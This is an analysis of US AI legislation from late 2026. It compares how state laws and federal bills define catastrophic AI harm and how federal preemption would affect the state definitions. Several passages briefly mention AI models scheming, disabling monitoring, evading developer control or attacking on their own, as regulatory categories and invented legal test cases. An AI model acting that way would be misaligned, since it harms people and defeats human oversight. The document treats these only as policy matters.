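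On the day the draft appeared, a group of House Democrats working on AI policy refused to support it. They wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as the basis for productive discussion. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which nevertheless considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

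In its post on the July bill, the Canary Institute observes that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on very large events, because the emergency orders and the assessors' standard both depend on catastrophic risk. It guesses that the sponsors set the severity thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with". The bill's history suggests a simpler explanation, since the sponsors took both numbers from existing state laws. The institute said it was glad to have thresholds at all, and none of its specific amendments would change them.

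## Federal proposals that define severe AI harm differently or not at all

The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' thresholds of more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage, but most other federal proposals set no number. Congress and the White House have considered overriding state AI laws without defining any harm. Several senators have defined severe harm by what an AI system does, regardless of how many people it hurts. Other measures let officials or companies decide what is dangerous.

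### Overriding state laws without defining a harm

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have exempted laws seen as facilitating AI. Negotiators tried to shorten it to five years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from the bill.

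The moratorium would have applied to state laws based on their effect on AI, so it would have treated a law about AI help with nerve agents the same as one about hiring software. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until almost three months after the vote against the moratorium, so that vote was not an endorsement of California's definition.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department team that works only on challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off part of a federal broadband grant program for any state whose AI rules were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). "Onerous" describes a law's burden on companies, regardless of how severe the harm it addresses is. The White House's letter calling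 Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" followed two months later.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* adds liability protections and preemption of state laws. Neither list includes catastrophic risk or national security, though such short lists could omit something the framework mentions briefly. The framework would rely on existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

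Supporters of a single national standard mostly argue from cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't help determine how many deaths a federal threshold should require. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

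A measure that only removes state rules doesn't need to define harm, but a federal standard that replaced laws like SB 53 would need to specify which dangers companies must address. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the framework real progress but "incomplete in areas like company transparency", which is the main subject of the state laws.

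### Definitions without a number

Two bipartisan U.S. Senate bills contain their own definitions of severe AI risk. Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Both bills list ways harm could occur, but neither sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

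| | SB 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal | Schiff–Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Catastrophic risk | Adverse AI incident | Covered artificial intelligence security risk |
| Severity threshold | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None | None |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Risk of weaponization by an adversary of the US government | Substantial help with a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon |
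| Critical infrastructure | Not listed separately from cyberattacks | Any threat to its safety or reliability | Disruption likely to have a significant impact on security, public health or safety |
| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Seven kinds of misbehavior, and "scheming" | Substantially reducing people's ability to oversee or stop the AI |
| Self-improvement | Not listed | Not listed | Included if it creates a substantial risk of another listed danger |
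| Foreign theft or use | Not listed | Only as weaponization | Included if it significantly threatens national security |
| Civil liberties and jobs | Not listed | "Significant erosion" | Not listed |
| What the term is for | Planning and disclosure by developers | Federal testing | An exemption from antitrust law |

### Hawley and Blumenthal: test first, regulate later

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The department would estimate how likely each model was to cause or suffer an "adverse AI incident". A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release a model without complying with the program, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

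The definition ranges from ordinary software faults to human extinction. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that replied in English after its operator told it to use French would arguably qualify. Only one of the seven kinds of misbehavior, acting unpredictably, must also be "harmful to humanity". The clause on society is narrower. It refers to the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition "and" healthy labor markets, so read literally, it would require an incident to damage all three.

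A definition this broad does less harm in a testing program than it would in a ban. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it did badly. If the definition included trivial faults, the result would be more testing and perhaps a confusing report. The same definition would be much more dangerous in the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, because it could let the Secretary of Commerce halt almost any model.

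The sponsors do not say outright why they set no threshold, but the bill's statement of purposes suggests that they want Congress to decide which dangers to regulate after seeing test results. The stated purposes include giving Congress empirical data "to ensure that regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including standards and licensing requirements.

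Hawley was also concerned about harms that a casualty count does not measure. He said Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take second place to AI, according to FedScoop. Mass layoffs or pervasive surveillance could affect millions of people without killing anyone, and SB 53 would not cover either.

Waiting for evidence still requires someone to decide first what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly objected that the "severe-risk evaluations" in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI framework relied on methods that do not yet exist. The Energy Department would find the harms on the Hawley–Blumenthal list at least as hard to evaluate. Testers can check whether a model tries to disable its monitoring software, but no laboratory test could show how likely the model is to erode labor markets.

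The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* went to the Senate Commerce Committee, the latest action listed on wtfvote.us' legislative tracking page for the bill.

### Blackburn: the states' term without their definition

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar Energy Department program in her much larger TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She outlined the proposal in December 2025 and released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on March 18, 2026 (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026).

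*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, has a section that closely resembles SB 53. Large frontier developers would write and carry out protocols to manage "catastrophic risk", publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers and their employees could report "critical safety incidents" anonymously. But the outline does not explain what makes a risk catastrophic, and "catastrophic risk" is not among the terms it lists for definition.

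Without a definition of catastrophic risk, developers would not know what their protocols should cover. The outline would also displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the term's meaning would help determine which state laws survived. A court that used California's definition would displace fewer state laws than one that took "catastrophic" to include any serious accident.

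In March, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, summarized the new draft without mentioning catastrophic-risk protocols. The summary is selective, so the omission does not prove that she had dropped them. It did mention the Energy Department program and gave loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries" as examples of adverse incidents.

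The summary began with a different duty, which would require AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users". Blackburn's duty of care has no severity threshold, so it covers many harms that the states' definition leaves out, and harm to one child could be enough. But because it protects users, it might not cover the attacks the states wrote their definition to address. If a terrorist made a nerve agent with a chatbot's help, most of the victims might never have used the chatbot.

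Blackburn did not explain why her proposal has no numerical threshold for harm. She said she wanted "one federal rulebook" to protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. Many of the harms she had in mind, such as copying a singer's voice or political bias in a chatbot's answers, do not involve casualties.

The Foundation for American Innovation also objected less to the draft's thresholds than to its requirement that developers hand over model weights. It noted that hackers broke into Energy Department systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014 and that Russian intelligence compromised the department's business networks in 2020. The same objection applies to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because a testing program that collected the weights of every frontier model would be an obvious target for the foreign adversaries it was meant to guard against. The foundation preferred voluntary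 tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with the leading developers.

### Schiff and Banks: a broad definition that frees companies

Schiff and Banks first offered their definition as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on July 13, 2026. Ten days later they introduced it as a separate bill, S. 5105, which went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*). Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, used the same term in a House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

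The bill would let companies share information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" without breaking antitrust law, which normally restricts cooperation between competitors. It would also let them agree to delay a model or limit its development if they first gave the Justice Department written notice, but it imposes no safety duties. If sued, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose.

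In this bill, as in Illinois's SB 3444, a broader definition gives companies more protection. A casualty threshold would narrow the exemption, and a threshold of 50 people would make it hard to use. For example, an engineer might find a flaw that lets outsiders copy a model's weights and suspect that a rival's model has it too. Before she could warn the rival, her company's lawyers would have to estimate whether a thief might use the copied weights to injure more than 50 people. Just Security, a national security law site, reports that antitrust law is already too unclear for in-house lawyers to approve direct contact between researchers at different companies.

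*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, emphasizes espionage by China, including the theft of models and "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. These acts can damage national security without directly hurting anyone, so a count of casualties would be a poor measure of them, though the sponsors do not make this argument themselves.

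The definition has no numerical threshold, so it depends on words such as "substantially" and "significant", which the bill leaves undefined. Competitors might exaggerate a modest danger to justify delaying products that neither of them was ready to sell. The bill's conditions on companies' conduct are meant to prevent this, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that doesn't meet them.

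The wording was still changing in July. The later text adds distillation and counts self-improvement by an AI only if it creates a "substantial" risk of another listed danger, rather than a "reasonable" one. It also removes "national economic security" from the clause on critical infrastructure. An AI-caused failure of a payment network that cost businesses billions but endangered nobody would easily have fit the earlier text, but under the later one a company would have to argue that the failure affected "security" in some other sense.

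### Leaving the decision to officials or companies

In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order that created a voluntary testing arrangement for frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it lets certain developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess dangers to national security and cybersecurity. Those two categories do not establish how much danger is too much.

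Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a separate accord on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. Illinois requires auditors to check a company's compliance with a law that defines catastrophic risk. The accord has no comparable statute, so each company and its auditor could agree on their own definition of "safety".

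Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and opposed anything that might slow the industry. The Foundation for American Innovation defends voluntary testing in more detail, arguing that companies and officials can develop standards together without creating an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. This flexibility is useful while testing methods are immature. But a company facing an expensive delay could quietly decide that a danger was acceptable, and courts or officials would have no statutory definition for judging that decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Associated Press that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to pass laws instead of relying on technology executives.

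Senate negotiators have discussed giving the decision to a government official instead. In September 2026 they debated letting the Secretary of Commerce ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

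A duty to take reasonable steps can cover a danger to 40 people as well as one to 40,000, and it can adapt as the technology changes. It also gives the Secretary a great deal of discretion. If the Secretary could block any model whose developer had been unreasonable, companies would have little idea in advance which models might be blocked. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill as early as the following week. In early December, the Associated Press still found no consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

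### Why Anthropic wants a number

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that uses the states' threshold to limit when the government could block an AI model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft that borrows language from California's AI laws. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

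Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not need a judge's approval in advance. The draft also seems to require the harm itself to be near, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's confusing definition of "imminent".

If officials could shut down a company's main product, the company would want a numerical threshold for harm. The threshold gives it something definite to argue about in court and keeps officials from using a minor accident to justify a ban. Baker Botts says the proposal aims to guard against the most serious risks without stifling innovation.

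The same number would prevent the government from suspending a model over a smaller disaster. The draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending models, so if a model was likely to help someone kill 40 people, no agency could suspend it unless the danger also passed $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts observes that the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The government might still have used the power, because the test is what a model might do in the near future.

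### Proposals for the next Congress

Several of the proposals awaiting the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, define danger by a model's abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit AI systems far more capable than people. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

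Sanders compares AI development to racing toward a cliff and says that the country must hit the brakes. A definition based on a model's abilities suits that purpose because it would let regulators act without predicting how many people the model would hurt. But it could prohibit a model even if its developer had excellent safeguards. California's definition avoids that problem because it depends on whether the model poses a foreseeable and material risk.

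Other lawmakers have proposed rules triggered by particular events. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would require companies to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards, unsafe self-improvement and loss of control over AI agents, even if these had not yet hurt anyone. Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, plans to make it a crime to deploy a model that results in the destruction of civilian populations.

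The new Congress will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal transparency and safety requirements to guard against catastrophic risk, with independent verification, fines and whistleblower protection. The firm's summary of his plans includes no numerical threshold.

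## What federal preemption would do to state definitions

Congress can displace, or preempt, state laws, and the laws that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte's proposal would preempt have changed as the proposal has developed. Their June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI development. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, with no end date. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one.

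Preemption would affect a state's definition through the duties that use it, since a definition imposes no duty by itself. If Congress displaced California's duty to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, the definition would stay in the state's code but have much less legal effect. Congress could instead leave existing state laws in place and forbid changes, which would fix the threshold at 50 people. It could also set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones.

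If California amended SB 53 so that a risk could be catastrophic when it threatens more than 10 people, instead of more than 50, a large developer's framework would have to address, for example, a model that could help someone poison 20 people with a nerve agent. The wording of the federal preemption clause would determine whether the amendment survives.

### The June draft: a three-year bar

Section 121 of the June draft would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would have exempted generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence suits. Hendrix (2026) adds in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that states would have kept their authority over activities at or after a model's deployment.

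Whether this clause preempts a state law depends on the activity the law regulates, not on how strict the law is. The clause could preempt only part of California's amendment, because the state's definition covers both the development and the deployment of a model. A duty to assess a model still in training looks like regulation of development, while a duty to publish a report on release looks more like regulation of deployment. A court could block the 10-person threshold for unreleased models and allow it for release reports, and a company would then have to apply two thresholds under one statute.

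The sponsors' intentions for the state frontier laws are also unclear. The FAQ from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office listed AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking, as California laws the draft would preempt. It listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 separately, as laws the draft would "federalize". The Washington Examiner wrote that the draft would not override Illinois's law and others like it. But Trahan's office also promised "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal rules. That suggests federal duties would have replaced the state ones, at least where the state laws regulate development.

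The bar would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. A preempted statute ordinarily remains on the books, so California could have passed its amendment in advance and started enforcing it when the bar expired. The draft's main federal duties would also have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress had then done nothing, the state definitions would again have been the only ones in force.

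### The July bill: "new substantive obligations"

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House text of H.R. 9925 says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in a "Covered Subject Area". These areas are disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

The bill does not define "new". The word could refer to any duty beyond those in the bill, in which case existing state laws would be preempted wherever they require more than the bill does. Or it could refer to any duty that a state adds after the bill passes, in which case existing state laws would remain in force, but states could not change their thresholds. California's 10-person amendment would probably be preempted under either reading, because it would require developers to plan for dangers that neither the bill nor the current state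 law covers.

The section-by-section summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is "aimed at" closely related laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. That statement and the word "enforce" support the view that the bill would preempt existing laws. But a court might give more weight to the word "new" than to a summary from one sponsor's office.

The bill's timetable makes the ambiguity more serious. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and displaced the existing state duties, a large developer might not be legally required to maintain a framework until March 2028. The wait for outside assessment would be longer, because a very large developer need not hire a verification organization until a year after the Commerce Department first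 licenses one that has room for clients. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this mismatch in timing. If existing state laws survived, they would fill much of the gap.

The federal definition also helps determine which state laws are preempted. The preemption clauses on disclosure and auditing refer to "catastrophic risks", and a danger to 20 people is too small to count as one under the federal definition. California could argue that its rules for such dangers are therefore not preempted. It would have the best chance with a separate law on "serious risks" that covered only incidents harming between 11 and 50 people.

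Developers could respond with a good argument that a state law on smaller attacks would still force them to disclose how they manage larger ones, because a company uses the same filters and tests to guard against a nerve-agent attack whether it would hurt 20 people or 200. The bill covers disclosure of developers' practices for mitigating catastrophic risks, which seems to include this case. The sponsors could settle this by stating whether the covered areas include lesser harms of the same kinds.

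The clause on incident reporting is less ambiguous. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum harm, and applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A state therefore could not lower the threshold at which developers must report harm. It also could not require developers of smaller models to report the theft of model weights, even though the federal bill would not require them to report it.

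Federal preemption would probably not affect California's whistleblower protections. They use a separate copy of the definition, in the Labor Code, and retaliation against employees is not one of the areas preemption would cover. California could perhaps lower the casualty threshold to 10 there, even if it could not do so elsewhere. The state would then protect an employee who warned of a danger to 20 people, even though the employer could leave that danger out of its published framework.

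Courts would have to settle these disputes, because the bill does not assign any official to decide which state laws it displaces. The Commerce Department could not lower the 50-person threshold by regulation, so if states were unable to act, only Congress could lower it.

### The November revision: a federal floor

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan's new version would preempt only less stringent state AI laws. It would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. This account, dated December 1, quotes no statutory wording and does not mention the definition of catastrophic risk, so it is unclear from it whether Trahan has kept the 50-person threshold. She could add the self-improvement duties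 without changing the definition, as Massachusetts senators did when they added a similar evaluation to California's wording.

A law of this kind sets a federal floor, while H.R. 9925 as introduced is closer to a ceiling because it stops states from demanding more. Under a floor, California's 10-person amendment should stand if it changes nothing else, because every risk that meets the 50-person threshold also meets the 10-person threshold. California would not have to prove that its law was more protective than the federal one, because an equally strict state law would also stand. The existing state definitions would therefore stand as long as the federal definition was no broader.

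Politico's description, as reported secondhand, does not specify who would decide which law is stricter. Courts would decide by default, probably after a developer argued that a state law was too weak to survive or a state defended its own rule. That could take years, and courts in different places could reach different answers. Congress could speed this up by giving the decision to the Commerce Department, but an administration that dislikes state regulation, as the current one does, could then label strict laws as weak.

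### A lower number with fewer pathways

The comparison gets harder if California lowers the threshold to 10 people and drops the control pathway. The table uses the federal definition in H.R. 9925, which Trahan may have changed.

| Possible incident | Federal definition: more than 50 people, all pathways | State definition: more than 10 people, no control pathway |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert, unpublished help with a nerve agent that injures 20 people | Not covered | Covered |
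| A model evades its developer's control and injures 60 people, without a cyberattack or crime-like conduct | Covered | Not covered |
| A model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that kills 60 people | Covered | Covered |

Neither definition is stricter overall. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find California's law less stringent because of the missing pathway and strike it down. No law would then require the developer to plan for the nerve-agent attack on 20 people. If the court compared them provision by provision, California could keep its lower threshold for weapons and unsupervised conduct, and the federal law would still cover models that evade control. A developer would then have to plan for all the incidents in the table.

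The provision-by-provision approach is better because a federal floor is meant to add protection, and a gap in a state law does no harm where federal law fills it. Trahan could have the bill preempt a state law only if it would excuse a developer from a federal requirement.

Dropping the pathway would not protect the lower number from preemption under the other two versions. Under the June draft, preemption would still have depended on whether the law regulated development. The July bill would still treat the wider planning duty as a new obligation, even though California had removed another duty at the same time.

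Proposed laws already contain such trade-offs. Michigan's HB 4668 has a threshold of more than 100 people and no control pathway, but it counts any cyberattack that a model assists, even when a human is in charge. A court could find the bill's definition weaker or stronger than the federal one, depending on which clause the court considered.

A lower threshold does not always make a law stricter. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits over harms that reached its severity threshold, so a lower threshold would have protected them more often. A court applying a federal floor would therefore have to determine what a state's definition does before comparing thresholds. H.R. 9925's ban on new obligations might not stop a state from passing such a liability shield, because a shield imposes no obligations.

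### When a federal rule can replace state reporting

California and New York already allow a comparable federal standard aimed at catastrophic risk to replace their incident-reporting rules. Illinois allows a federal standard to replace its whole act, if the standard's treatment of catastrophic risk is substantially equivalent and its audit rules are at least as strict.

These provisions differ from preemption because a federal law qualifies only if the state accepts it, and a developer may still follow the state's rules.

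California and New York also don't require the federal definition to match their own word for word. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would have a good chance of qualifying in both states. They set a 72-hour deadline, as New York does, and cover stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. The added pathway for cyber weapons should not matter, since it makes the federal definition broader.

Illinois might refuse because its own audit is broader. The federal audit would check only whether a developer complied with its own framework, while the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and public statements. The federal verification organizations would go further than an Illinois audit, but only for the very largest developers.

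The provisions give states a mild reason to keep the shared definition. If Illinois lowered its threshold to 10 people, a federal law that didn't cover risks to 20 people would be harder to call substantially equivalent, and companies could lose the chance to follow one set of rules. That reason would be weaker in California and New York, because a federal standard aimed at larger disasters would still address much of what the state defined as catastrophic risk.

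These provisions would be useful under a federal floor, because a state could keep its own law and still let companies file one report. A federal ceiling that displaced state reporting duties would leave developers with no state duty to satisfy by other means.

### Arguments for a ceiling, a floor or divided roles

The usual argument for a ceiling is that one national rule would cost less than fifty state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association supports this argument with an estimate of $600 billion in federal savings. OpenAI has asked for a national standard limited to the most capable models and the worst harms. Hendrix lists the trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council as supporters of the June draft.

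Preempting the state definitions would save companies little at present, because the three state laws already share one definition and differ mostly in the duties they impose. A federal ceiling would mainly protect companies against future changes to the definition.

That protection matters to developers because they can't easily train a separate model for each state. If one state lowered the threshold to 10, companies might have to test every major model against that number. That state's legislators would in effect set the standard for the country, although voters elsewhere couldn't remove them. The burden would be moderate under a disclosure law like SB 53, but much heavier if a state used the definition to block models.

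Supporters of a floor worry more about a national rule that is too weak and hard to change. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than no bill because of its sweeping preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July bill for having no sunset clause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, which would leave the decision to Congress.

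There is a strong case for making the federal casualty threshold a floor. Nobody has shown that 50 people is the right number, and H.R. 9925 would use it for emergency orders as well as planning. If an attack harmed 30 people next year, a state could respond within months under a floor, but under H.R. 9925 it might have to wait for Congress.

The main objection to a federal floor is political. Many Republicans and companies would get preemption in return for accepting federal duties. Under a floor, a large developer would take on federal audits and emergency orders and still face every stricter state law. Obernolte has not yet signed on to Trahan's changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Losing preemption of those stricter laws may be part of the reason.

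Congress could also regulate catastrophic risk itself and leave other harms to the states. Section 9(c) of H.R. 9925 does much of this. States could still protect children from harms from AI use, set rules for their own AI purchases, and regulate companies that use AI, for instance through civil rights or privacy law. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had criticized the June draft.

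Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, for example, would have required developers to have one plan for catastrophic risk and another for protecting children from chatbots. If Congress enacted H.R. 9925 and Utah then passed HB 286, the federal law would probably block the first requirement and allow the second. A state could still address chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, but it could not require a developer to publish a plan for preventing a biological attack that might kill thousands.

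That division makes some sense, because a pathogen would spread across state borders and the federal government has better intelligence about foreign attackers. But states would still have to respond to the disaster. California's incident reports now go to its Office of Emergency Services. Under H.R. 9925, developers would report to the Commerce Department, and only state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. They could also sue to enforce the federal law, so a state would help enforce a definition it could not change. The bill does not say whether an attorney general could share a report with the state's emergency officials, and it restricts access to those with a specific need to know. The sponsors could fix this by letting emergency agencies opt in too.

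### After the November 2026 elections

H.R. 9925 will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original package could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

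Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes a federal floor, which states could exceed, more likely than it was in June, and Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte. DLA Piper reports that in June the two jointly argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

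Passing a federal floor would still require a bipartisan deal. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto a bill that left strict state laws standing, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) said in June that preempting state AI laws would also require a bipartisan deal.

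Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. They disagree much more about how far states may go beyond a federal law.

Until a federal law passes, states are free to change their definitions. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. If a state lowers the 50-person threshold before then, a federal ceiling would take away a protection that people in that state already had, which would make the ceiling harder to enact.

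## Cases that test the shared definition

The dispute over preemption matters partly because the competing definitions give different results in some cases. This section compares three texts. The first is SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which contains the definition that New York and Illinois share. The second is the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The third is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July.

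### Seven invented cases

The cases in this table are invented, and each involves a frontier model. The definition covers risks rather than events, so "yes" means a foreseeable and material chance of such an event would be a catastrophic risk.

| Invented case | SB 53 | June draft | H.R. 9925 | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist with a model's unpublished, expert help releases a chemical weapon that kills exactly 50 people and injures nobody else | No | No | No | "More than 50 people" |
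| A model acting alone attacks ten hospitals over two months, and six patients die at each | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | "Single incident" |
| A person builds malware with a model's help, then directs an attack that kills 60 | No | No | Yes, if the malware is a "cyber weapon" and the help was not public | The list of weapons |
| A model gives unpublished but elementary help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | "Expert-level" or "not publicly available" |
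| A model's unpublished, expert help speeds up a chemical attack that would have killed the same 60 people anyway | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | "Materially contribute" or "as a result of" |
| A medical chatbot's faulty advice kills 60 | No | No | No | The list of pathways |
| A model acting alone hacks a company, whose shares lose $2 billion in value, with little other damage | No | Arguable | No | The exclusion for lost equity value |

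The chemical attack that kills exactly 50 people falls one casualty short of the threshold in all three texts, so one seriously injured survivor would bring it over. The exact cutoff hardly matters before the event, because nobody can predict a death toll so precisely. A developer that foresaw such an attack would have to consider that it might kill 30 people or 300, and the chance of the larger toll could make the risk catastrophic.

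The cutoff could affect whether the developer has to report the attack. SB 53 and H.R. 9925 both require a report of harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The developer could argue that no such risk had materialized, since only 50 people died. The other reportable events don't cover a terrorist who simply asks a chatbot for help, so the developer might have no duty to tell the authorities that its model had helped kill 50 people. The state could answer that the attack was a smaller result of the same catastrophic risk, and a court might agree. The June draft largely avoided this problem because it also made "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" reportable, which presumably includes a safety filter letting a terrorist's questions through.

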